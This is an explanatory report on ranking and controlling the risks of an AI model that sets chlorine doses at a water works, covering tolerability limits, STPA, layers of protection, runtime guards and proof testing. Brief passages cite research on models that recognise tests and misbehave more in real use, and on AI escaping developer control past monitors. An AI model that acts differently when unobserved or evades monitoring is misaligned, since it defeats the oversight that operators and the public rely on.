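HSE tells operators to assess the risk to the person most exposed. If a water treatment works supplies 20,000 people and a chlorine overdose kills two of them once in 1,000 years, the average customer's risk of being killed this way is 1 in 10 million a year. That average looks broadly acceptable, but the person nearest the works might receive much more chlorine.

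Individual risk also does not account for how many people die in the same accident. HSE has a separate criterion for this societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes a later HSE document that extends this limit to other death tolls by keeping the number of deaths times the frequency constant. For two or more deaths, the limit is then 1 in 200 a year, and the broadly acceptable region starts a hundred times lower, at 1 in 20,000. An overdose once in 1,000 years is between the two, so the works would have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

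These figures are only a rough guide for water. HSE based the 50-death criterion on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and says it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. It has also withdrawn the later document, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, add that companies often confuse individual and societal risk. Both limits cover all the hazards a person or population faces, so a waterworks that compares the risk from one AI failure with the whole limit fails to account for the other hazards.

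### Gross disproportion

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline to do so only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". An operator must therefore install a control even if the burden somewhat outweighs the harm it would prevent.

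For a numerical comparison, the operator divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for it, but has rules of thumb from nuclear safety, where it has used a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

Suppose the works is considering the separate chlorine analyser, which would stop nine out of ten overdoses. It costs £60,000 to buy and £9,000 a year to maintain, or £240,000 over 20 years, in the same 2003 prices as the injuries. Preventing nine-tenths of a £7.07m loss that occurs once in 1,000 years is worth about £6,360 a year, or £127,000 over 20 years. The cost is 1.9 times the benefit, which is below even the lowest public factor, 2, so it is not grossly disproportionate and the works should install the analyser.

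The answer depends heavily on the assumed frequency:

| Overdoses without the analyser | Benefit over 20 years | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | £127,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 3,000 years | £42,000 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | £13,000 | 18.9 |

In the middle row the ratio is 5.7, which is 2.8 times the disproportion factor of 2, but HSE would probably not accept that as a reason to refuse the analyser. Its checklist says that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than the uncertainty is not compelling evidence. In the bottom row the works could refuse, provided it could defend its frequency estimate to within a factor of about nine. Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, slightly strengthens the case for the analyser because HSE discounts future costs faster than future safety benefits.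 This lowers the top ratio to about 1.7.

An operator may not use the calculation to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective, and HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure. Most British decisions don't involve the calculation at all, because inspectors compare the plant with good practice instead. That comparison is a weaker guide for AI, because good practice for a model that sets a chlorine pump's dose is still forming, while good practice for the pump itself is decades old.

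### Ranking without probabilities

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes a different approach. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and John Thomas set it out in their 2018 *STPA Handbook*. It treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident can happen even though every part works as designed. Thomas (2020) gives four steps, which at the water works would go as follows:

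1. Define the losses to prevent, such as death, illness and loss of supply, and the hazards that lead to them, here water with too much or too little chlorine.
2. Draw the control structure. The model recommends a dose to staff, staff send a setting to the controller, the controller drives the pump, and sensor readings flow back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given at the wrong moment, or given for too long or too short a time. One example is staff returning to conventional dosing too late.
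4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Staff might be late because the procedure requires a manager's signature and no manager works at night.

A list of component failures would miss the last example, because nothing in it is broken. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that older methods' assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete for plants full of computers.

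Leveson argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy", because past data describe past systems and companies usually build a new system to do something differently. Software makes the problem worse. A pump's maker can count failures per thousand hours because pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out, and conventional software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. Its apparent failure rate is the rate at which the plant produces those conditions, so a change in the river or the staff rota can alter that rate even if the code stays the same.

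This is a strong argument against using a failure rate from another site, but a weaker one against measuring the rate locally. A site with stable conditions can count how often its own software fails, though the count stops being valid when conditions change.

STPA's standard steps produce an unranked list, so a water works with 80 unsafe control actions and one budget still has to decide which to address first. Because analysts trace every action to a loss, they can sort the list by the severity of that loss. This helps little at the water works, where many dosing errors lead to the same loss, poisoned customers. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a case study on electric aircraft that take off vertically, adds a second score for the impact of the controller involved. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson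 supervised, replaces the probability axis of the risk matrix with the effectiveness of the mitigations. Effectiveness is easier to judge than the chance of an accident, because engineers can inspect and test a control, but it still depends partly on likelihood, because they have to estimate how often the control will work.

### What is different about AI

The first difficulty is a shortage of data. If a system runs for *n* years without a failure, its operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Three years without an overdose at the water works are therefore compatible with a rate of one a year. Demonstrating a rate below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without a failure, or 30 years at each of 100 identical sites. Conventional equipment can approach such totals because the same valve stays in service for decades. But a vendor may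 update an AI model every few months, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic developer of advanced AI whose own coding agents can change its software. The hazards identified include a stop command that arrives too late because approval is slow, and an upgrade that changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old model. The paper deliberately does not rank its findings, because severity and likelihood estimates need operating data that developers do not publish. Estimates from public documents "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding".

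The study covers software companies rather than plants and relied on published descriptions of how those companies work. The researchers acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Their refusal to rank the hazards is still instructive, because they left the task to whoever has the incident histories and monitoring records. An operator has some of these records. The works can count false alarms, overridden recommendations and sensor faults, and use those counts to rank frequent problems. Like the researchers, it has little data for ranking the rare overdose.

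Testing provides only part of the evidence needed to rank risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so test results may understate how often they misbehave in service. This matters for a language model that drafts operating instructions. A small model trained only on flow and chlorine readings is unlikely to have that ability, but its tests are also limited because there are few records from extreme conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models, and lists estimating severity and likelihood among the areas with unresolved problems.

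Sites that use the same model can share its errors. Suppose 100 water works each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an overdose each year. If the causes are independent, the chance that two or more works have one in the same year is about 1 in 200. If the only cause is a flaw in a model they all use, all 100 could overdose together once in 1,000 years. The expected number of overdoses and the entry in each works' register are the same in both cases, but in the second no neighbouring works could send clean water or spare staff. An operator cannot see this risk in its own records, but it can ask the vendor how many other sites run the same version and whether they all receive updates on the same day.

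Attackers also make risks harder to rank, because they choose when to act and look for the weakest point. Ten years without an attack may mean only that nobody has tried, and a new control on one route can lead an attacker to try another. Some estimation is possible for cyber misuse, where Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts can draw on a standard breakdown of attack steps and decades of threat intelligence. They found no comparable basis for estimating how often an AI might escape its developer's control, an event with no catastrophic precedent.

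One practical response is to stop estimating how often the AI fails and assume that it will at some point recommend the highest dose it can output. The works can then rank its AI uses by how much harm the worst output could do and how many sound controls could prevent that harm. Engineers can calculate how much protection each layer provides from the known failure rates of its equipment. This approach overstates the risk from a good model, and an operator that applied it everywhere would spend too much on trivial uses. For the few AI outputs that can hurt people, however, overstating the risk is safer than relying on a made-up failure rate.

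### From rank to money and time

A rank has an effect only when the company attaches a rule to it. The Ministry of Defence uses rank to decide which level of management must review and accept a risk. At the water works, such a rule would send the overdose risk to the board and the missing audit trail to a compliance manager. The Ministry also reproduces an international example in which the rank can set a deadline for the response. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends combining the risk registers of individual systems into one enterprise-wide profile, so that senior leaders can oversee the risks and assign resources.

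A ranking of risks, however, does not show operators which controls to spend money on. Cox warns that operators cannot allocate resources effectively by matrix category, partly because a colour does not show what a control costs or how much risk it removes. Suppose a £3,000 change to the pump controller would cap the dose and prevent half of all overdoses. It would be far better value per pound than the analyser, so the works should do it first.

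Under HSE's guidance, the operator has to compare each option with the present situation and choose the option, or combination, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. If the cap and the analyser fail independently, together they prevent 95% of overdoses for £243,000, a ratio of 1.8, so the works should install both. A manager could not rule out the analyser on the grounds that the cap halves its remaining benefit and raises its ratio from 1.9 to 3.8, because that ratio compares the analyser with a works that already has the cap.

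The cap and the analyser need not be put in place at the same time. HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable during planned maintenance even when a special shutdown to install it would not be. The works could set the cap this week and fit the analyser at the spring shutdown. Until then, the overdose risk is higher than the board has agreed to accept in the long run. The board therefore also has to decide whether the AI should keep recommending doses during that period or the works should return to dosing in proportion to flow.

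## How controls are chosen

Before paying for the dose cap and the analyser, the water works needs to know whether they would make an overdose rare enough. Engineers usually look first for controls that rely as little as possible on people doing the right thing, then calculate how often accidents would still happen with those controls in place.

### The hierarchy of controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks measures in five levels. Eliminating the hazard is best, followed by substituting something safer. Engineering controls such as barriers rank third, administrative controls such as procedures and training fourth, and protective equipment last. The top three generally work better because they need little human action, whereas the bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. The EU AI Act puts its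 measures for providers in a similar order.

NIOSH wrote its list for hazardous exposures at work, but an operator can draw up a comparable one for AI:

1. Do not use AI for the task. The water works keeps dosing in proportion to flow.
2. Keep the AI advisory. The model recommends a dose and has no connection to the pump.
3. Limit its authority. The model may move the dose by up to 10% from the conventional setting.
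4. Guard its output. A separate mechanism blocks any dose above a fixed limit.
5. Supervise it. Staff watch the dose and step in when it looks wrong.

The second option is weaker than its position suggests, because it relies on human review, which is an administrative control. The 10% limit probably protects customers better, unless staff can judge the dose without the model, for example by testing a sample by hand.

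Thapa and colleagues combine several of these options in what they call "bounded deployment". The operator restricts what the AI may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it could cause. It also keeps a way to undo the AI's changes and requires human approval before some actions.

An operator can also change the plant instead of the AI. At the waterworks, a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose would prevent an overdose whether the command came from the model, a tired employee or an intruder. But it might also be too small to treat dirty floodwater, which needs more chlorine. NIOSH warns that a substitute can bring new risks, and notes that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage. A waterworks about to replace its pumps should therefore choose their size before it buys the model.

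### Layer of protection analysis

The hierarchy does not show how many controls are enough. Chemical and fuel companies often calculate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes the basic method. Analysts compare the frequency of an initiating event, which could lead to an accident, with a target and work out how much the controls must reduce the risk. They express the result as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a control fails when needed.

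British fuel depots took up LOPA after an explosion at Buncefield in December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and its vapour ignited. Their guidance is the Process Safety Leadership Group's 2009 report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under it, a control counts as a protection layer only if it passes three tests:

- It is effective, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another layer.
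- It is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer.
- It is auditable, so that staff can check that it still works.

At the water works, suppose that a dangerously high dose from the AI gets past the staff who review it 0.5 times a year. This figure and those below are new estimates and replace those in the risk register. Three layers of protection remain. The pump controller has a hard limit on the dose. A separate chlorine analyser triggers an automatic shutdown of the pump, called a trip. A third instrument sounds an alarm on its own panel, and a member of staff who did not approve the dose closes the outlet valve.

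| Event | Probability or frequency | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI dose | 0.5 a year | Once in 2 years |
| Hard limit fails | PFD 0.1 | Once in 20 years |
| Analyser trip fails | PFD 0.01 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Response to the alarm fails | PFD 0.1 | Once in 20,000 years |

The frequency of an overdose is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. This meets the works' target of 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. For a single fuel-tank scenario that kills two to ten people, the British guidance places any frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year in the middle, ALARP region. The works must therefore still consider cheap improvements.

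Analysts cannot choose these probabilities freely, because the guidance follows BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems. They can assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from instrumented protection that does not meet the standard, so an ordinary analyser trip would count as 0.1 and the result would be 0.0005, five times the target. They must also assume that a plant's ordinary control system has at least 0.0876 dangerous failures a year, about one in 11 years, even if its record looks better. When a failure of the control system starts the event, that system may supply only one of the protection layers. At the works, the hard limit is that layer, so the alarm needs its own panel.

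### When one fault defeats two layers

Suppose the works saves money by using one analyser for both the AI and the trip. If dirt on the sensor makes it read low, the model raises the dose. The trip gets the same low reading, so it doesn't stop the pump. The trip can't be credited as protection against an event caused by the sensor it relies on. The frequency therefore becomes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year, fifty times the target. If the alarm used that analyser too, the frequency would be 0.05 a year, or one overdose every 20 years.

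This assumes that the analyser causes every wrong dose. If it causes only a tenth of them, analysts calculate the two groups separately and add the results. The analyser faults contribute 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 a year, and the other errors contribute 0.000045. The total is still more than five times the target.

Buying a better model would not be enough to meet the target. Even if wrong doses fell to the lowest rate that the standard allows operators to claim for an ordinary control system, the works would be at 0.0876 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00088 a year, nearly nine times the target. A second analyser would bring the works back below the target.

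*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes similar mistakes that regulators found in real LOPA studies from British fuel depots. Some companies claimed credit for an alarm on the same gauge whose failure had started the event. In one study, where a second worker checked the first one's tank reading, the analysts gave each worker an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one error in a million. But colleagues at the same site tend to make related mistakes, and specialists at HSE regard even 0.001 as a very low error rate that needs strong evidence. One engineer did not know where his company's error figures came from and remembered only that it had always used them. The paper gives no count of how often each mistake occurred.

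The same reasoning applies to a person who checks an AI. The fuel-storage guidance requires analysts to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If both use the same wrong information, the check has no benefit. Staff who compare the recommended dose with the analyser reading behind it will usually agree with the model. Testing a sample by hand gives them information the model did not have.

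HSE's *Control systems* notes that layers can share power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel, as well as sensors. If one technician calibrates both analysers with the same faulty sample, both will give wrong readings. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in engineering, reports that the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use versions with different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that faults in learned components are often correlated, so a backup should use a different algorithm or kind of sensor.

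### Runtime guards

The hard limit at the works is the simplest kind of runtime guard. More capable guards follow the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simpler controller that is safe, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the system. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers and update control software on systems where a failure would be dangerous. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft functions too complex to verify by the usual means.

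According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a guard of this kind is meant to restrict the AI's authority, so that the AI acts only while the conditions for safe operation hold. The guard does not make the AI itself easier to verify, but it suits an operator that cannot inspect its vendor's model, because the operator needs to verify only the monitor and the fallback.

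The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still correct the problem. Suppose treated water takes 15 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the analyser. By the time the reading is too high, 15 minutes' worth of overdosed water is already in the pipe, and switching to conventional dosing cannot remove the chlorine from it. The monitor could instead calculate the concentration from the pump rate and the flow, and switch before any overdosed water leaves, or the works could add a tank that holds the water until the analyser has checked it.

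A safe controller's "region of attraction" is the set of conditions from which it can bring a system back to safety. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, write that the AI's freedom depends on how much of this region engineers can certify. If they can certify only a small part, the monitor takes over often and the AI adds little. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region for mobile robots by using several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. Their system remained safe when they injected faults. But a robot following a path is much easier to describe mathematically than a river in flood, so a water company could not assume the same result.

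Even a simple limit can be hard to set. A chlorine pump speed that is right at noon might produce five times the intended concentration at night, when little water flows. A fixed cap low enough to be safe at night would leave the water short of chlorine by day. The cap therefore has to vary with flow, and the guard needs a flow meter to apply it. If the guard uses the same meter as the model, a fault in that meter will affect both.

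Limits can also be too strict. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, notes that overly simple limits can make an AI behave just like the limiter that enforces them (reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). The operator then has the cost and complexity of the AI without its benefit.

A guard also needs a rule that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. For chlorine, the rule is a safe range in milligrams per litre. A written procedure for switching substation equipment has no such rule, because steps that are each permissible can be fatal in the wrong order. Software could check part of the procedure, for example by refusing to energise a line that people are working on, but a procedure that passed this check could still be unsafe. A forecast that a generator will run for another month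 has no safe range either. A guard could check a camera system's conclusion that a railway track is clear only by observing the track itself.

When engineers can't write a rule for the output, they can monitor the input instead and switch the AI off when conditions differ from its training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find gaps in that data when there are many variables. At the works, temperature, flow and cloudiness might each be in their normal range, but in a combination missing from the training data. The model's confidence is not a reliable warning, since classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence.

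### Can an AI be a protection layer?

So far the AI has been a source of danger, but it might also provide protection. A model could recognise an unusual pattern in the readings and stop the pump before the chlorine reached the trip's limit. TR 5469 sorts such uses by the AI's role, which it calls the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make automated decisions | Model that stops the pump |
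| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no automated decisions | Model that diagnoses analyser faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, with automated decisions possible (B1) or not (B2) | Tool that helps write the trip's software |
| C | Outside the safety system, but affects it indirectly | AI dosing model |
| D | Outside the safety system and unable to affect it | Report-writing software on a separate network |

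The dosing model is at level C because its errors determine how often the trip has to act.

The technical report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but additional methods can close the gap. No known methods are sufficient for Class III technology. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be in Class I.

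For Class III technology, TR 5469 offers no suitable set of methods at any level from A1 to C. This gap affects the dosing model as well as an AI trip. If the dosing model is in Class III, the works would have to bring it down to level D, perhaps by setting limits so tight that no output could trigger the trip. At levels A1 to C, the scheme also covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. The scheme is an example rather than a set of requirements, and reflects the methods known when ISO and IEC published the report in 2024.

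ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. It registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The second part, described in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, will give guidance on AI inside safety functions and on conventional safety functions that protect against AI. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is complete, an operator that wants credit for an AI layer has to make its own case.

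Most of that case would rest on testing. To claim a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the works would need about 300 demands without a failure. A model that fails one demand in 100 on average has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent demands, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If the model failed once during testing, the works would need about 470 demands in total. At the same confidence, claiming a PFD below 0.1 takes 29 demands without a failure, and claiming one below 0.001 takes about 3,000.

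Normal operation would take far too long to produce 300 demands. In the worked example, a bad dose gets past the hard limit 0.05 times a year, so 300 demands on the trip would take 6,000 years. The demands therefore have to come from tests, and the statistics then hold only if the test data are similar enough to real use. Three hundred variations on one simulated flood count as far fewer than 300 demands, because a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. An ordinary analyser is easier to justify, because engineers know how it fails and have failure rates from similar instruments.

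An AI trip also has to be independent of the AI it protects against. Two models trained on the same records may both fail in a flood unlike any in those records. TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data, hardware and sensors to make shared errors less likely. These measures don't guarantee independence, so the works would still have to test both models on the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together.

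A tenfold reduction therefore seems achievable for a well-tested AI layer that uses its own sensors, but a hundredfold reduction would be hard to justify. The works can also install the model as an extra safeguard without counting it in the calculation. Customers still benefit if it works.

### When a person counts as a layer

The worked example gives the alarm response a PFD of 0.1. HSE considers that typical of a well-designed system, and says 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These are design values, and real performance varies. Chambers and Pearson say the same person can be much less reliable from one hour to the next, for reasons including the time of day, fatigue, illness, stress and experience.

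The 0.1 covers the whole layer, which according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes the sensor, the alarm, the person who responds and the equipment they operate. An operator that claims more than a tenfold risk reduction has to treat the whole layer as a safety system under BS EN 61511.

The first condition for giving an alarm any credit is that staff have time to notice it, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and finish doing it before the accident becomes unavoidable. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives an example of a tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If staff need five minutes to stop the flow, another 100 cubic metres will enter and raise the level by 20 cm, so the alarm has to sound 20 cm below the trip. At the water works, an alarm 30 minutes before the water leaves might be early enough, but one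 only two minutes before would get no credit. Analysts should base the time needed on an inexperienced employee who has never dealt with this alarm.

Staff also need an alarm that clearly indicates the hazard and stands out from other alarms, a written response procedure, and regular practice. If they have to consult a supervisor before acting, the guidance advises caution about claiming any credit for their response.

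The person who responds to an alarm should not be the one whose mistake started the event. In the simplest and most cautious form of LOPA, the response earns no credit if they are the same person. If one person runs the works at night, approves the wrong dose and then has to respond to the alarm, the response no longer counts as a layer of protection, and the calculated frequency rises to 0.0005 a year, five times the target. A more detailed analysis might allow some credit, but HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, calls it "problematic" to demonstrate that staff and their tasks are independent. HSL also considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, where many failures depend on each other, which is a serious limitation for AI because it tends to add such dependencies.

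False alarms can undermine a layer that meets all these conditions on paper. Suppose an AI checks the plant every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of its checks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, staff would get about 88 false alarms. If a dangerous event happens once a year and the AI always detects it, there are about 88 false alarms for each real one. At the works, where wrong doses occur 0.5 times a year, there would be about 175 for each real one. A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate under normal conditions, but staff who answered its alarms would soon learn that they are nearly always false.

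Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one a year if the errors were independent. But it would delay the response by an hour, and a dirty sensor would probably cause the same error both times. Confirming the alarm with a different instrument is faster and catches errors caused by a dirty sensor. The works could also send the AI's warnings to a maintenance log, so that its safety alarm stays rare and distinct.

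### More autonomy or stricter limits

People are often the weakest layer, which is the main argument for giving AI more autonomy. A person who responds correctly nine times in ten is much less reliable than a good automatic trip, and some equipment acts too fast for anyone to approve each step. The hierarchy of controls also ranks measures higher if they need little human action. Suppose staff who set the dose by hand made two dangerous errors a year and had the same three layers behind them. The overdose frequency would be 0.0002 a year, twice the target. The model, with 0.5 errors a year, would meet the target, so insisting on manual dosing would put customers at greater risk.

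Removing a human check can improve the calculated result. Suppose the night-shift employee currently catches half of the model's dangerous doses. Without that review, uncaught dangerous doses would double to one a year. But the employee would no longer have approved them, so the calculation could include credit for the employee's response to the alarm. The frequency would be 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, which equals the target, compared with 0.0005 with the review. This result depends on the cautious rule about repeated errors and on a guess about how many doses the employee catches. It also conflicts with CISA's advice to limit AI control without a person in the loop. Still, an operator should check whether an approval step adds protection or only prevents the same person from acting as a later safeguard.

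Supporters of strict limits reply that a model may make fewer mistakes than staff in ordinary weeks and then recommend the wrong dose every hour during a flood. No realistic number of tests could rule this out. HSE prefers simple technical measures to complex ones, and a hard limit takes little effort compared with gathering the evidence needed to do without it.

A control system gets no credit for failing less often than about once in 11 years, partly because companies may change ordinary control systems without the rigorous reassessment that a safety system requires. This reason applies to a model that its vendor updates every few months, however capable it is. Advocates of autonomy would have a stronger case that the limit is unfair to a good model if the operator had frozen the model and tested it as thoroughly as a trip.

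An operator can give the AI considerable freedom within strict limits when a simple rule defines a safe output. The dosing model could adjust the pump without approval, inside a range that a separate mechanism enforces, with an independent analyser as a backup. The case for autonomy is much weaker when no such rule exists and an error would injure people before anyone could respond, as on a railway that uses AI cameras to look for people on a level crossing. The railway can keep its existing barriers and signals and use the cameras only as an extra, lower the speed limit so that drivers have time to stop, or replace the crossing with a bridge.

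## How controls are kept working

The analyser trip at the water works keeps its PFD of 0.01 only if someone tests it regularly. The trip is needed only when a dangerous dose gets past the hard limit, about once in 20 years. If its relay failed in January, nobody would know until the next test or the next overdose. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Other faults are easy to spot, such as a blank analyser screen or a trip that stops the pump for no reason. A proof test is a periodic test for hidden faults.

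### How often to test

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per year and τ the number of years between tests. If the trip fails at a constant rate, the chance that it has failed *t* years after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance of a dead trip therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, and the next test resets it. The average height of that line is half its final value:

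PFD ≈ λ × τ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* derives the same formula for university students and notes that the result, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), is also the share of time a safety system is out of action. If the trip has 0.02 hidden failures a year and the works tests it yearly, the PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or about 88 hours a year without the trip's protection. The other layers in this table are unchanged.

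| Time between tests | PFD of the trip | Overdoses a year | One overdose in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 3 years | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 6,700 years |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 4,000 years |

With the same equipment, testing every five years raises the works' average overdose frequency to two and a half times its target of 0.0001 a year. Two years is the longest interval that meets the target, with no margin. These figures are averages, and the risk rises between tests. By the end of a five-year interval, the trip has nearly a one in ten chance of having failed, and the overdose frequency is about 0.0005 a year.

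When a test finds the trip broken, the trip has on average been broken for half the test interval. After a failed yearly test, the works should therefore check its records for the whole year to see whether a dangerous dose went out.

The formula works only when real demands are much rarer than tests, because testing is meant to reveal a failure before it leads to an overdose. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. At the works, with 0.05 demands a year, yearly testing gives a product of 0.05. A five-year interval gives 0.25, which is hard to call far below 1.

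If the works keeps running without the trip during a month-long repair after each failure, the PFD rises by a further 0.02 × 1/12, or about 0.0017. Lundteigen and Rausand leave this term out when the plant is in a safe state during the repair. Switching to conventional dosing only partly achieves a safe state, because it removes the model's errors but the conventional controller still makes its own.

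### Tests that miss part of the control

A test can pass while the control is broken. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that some parts cannot be tested without destroying them, stopping the process or exposing workers to danger, and that some test methods miss certain faults. Because overdosing the town's water to test the trip would be dangerous, a technician at the works instead pours a sample of known strength into the analyser. This test does not reveal a blocked pipe between the analyser and the water main.

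HSE's worked example is a shut-off valve with an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant tests the valve fully every four years, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Also moving the valve part of the way every three months finds the faults that cause 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, which lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 0.014, because only the full test every four years finds the remaining faults.

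The same arithmetic applies to the water works. Suppose half of the trip's hidden failures are in the analyser and half are in the relay that cuts power to the pump. Staff test the analyser every month but test the relay only once every five years, because that test stops the pump and interrupts dosing. The analyser contributes 0.0004 to the PFD and the relay contributes 0.025, so the works misses its target despite the monthly tests.

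### Checking the failure rate

The figure of 0.02 failures a year is an estimate, which operators can compare with the results of their own tests. In 2008 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF published rules for doing this on oil and gas installations. The operator must halve the test interval if the observed failure rate is more than twice the assumed rate and its whole 90% confidence interval lies above the assumed rate. The operator may consider doubling the test interval if the observed rate is less than half the assumed rate and its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. In SINTEF's example, 800 smoke detectors should have about 11 hidden failures in two years but tests find only two, so the operator may consider doubling the test interval.

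A single trip cannot provide such evidence in practice. At 0.02 failures a year, the works would need about 115 years without a failure before SINTEF's rule allowed a longer interval. A hundred works with the same trip could pool their records and reach that total in 14 months. Small operators therefore have to share data or keep the interval unchanged. SINTEF also caps the interval at 36 months, the longest gap between maintenance shutdowns offshore Norway, which would rule out a five-year interval.

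If several analysers fail because technicians made the same calibration error, SINTEF recommends finding the cause instead of testing more often. Extra tests can themselves cause failures, for example when a technician forgets to reconnect the trip afterwards. The current edition of SINTEF's guidance, *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), covers management of change as well as failure rates and test intervals.

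### Why a model is not like a relay

The PFD formula requires a constant failure rate and equipment that is as good as new after each test. A relay comes close to meeting both conditions until it wears out. It is about equally likely to stick on any day of the year, and a technician who finds it stuck replaces it.

A model's failure rate, like that of other software, changes with the conditions at the plant. Testing a model does not restore it to as-new condition. Passing the same test every year may show only that the model file is unchanged, even though conditions in the river are now different.

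The averaging is also misleading when failures and demands have the same cause. Suppose an AI trip fails only during floods, which take up 1% of the year. The formula's logic would give it a PFD of 0.01. But if half of all dangerous doses occur during floods, the trip fails half the times it is needed, so its true PFD is 0.5. A relay is no more likely to stick during floods than at other times. The works can therefore use the formula for the equipment around the model, but it needs other methods for the model itself.

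### Kinds of drift

Drift can start with the inputs, such as cloudier water from a second river, or with the instruments, such as a replacement sensor that reads slightly high. CISA adds that changes to the production process can make a model less accurate.

The relationship between the inputs and the right answer can also change. Liquid chlorine solution loses strength in warm storage, so a dose that was correct last month may be too weak today. This is harder to notice than a change in the inputs, because the model's readings of flow, temperature and cloudiness all look normal.

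A model can affect the data that engineers later use to retrain it. If staff follow its dose recommendations for a year, the records will contain few examples of other doses, and a model trained on them will learn little about the effects of higher or lower doses.

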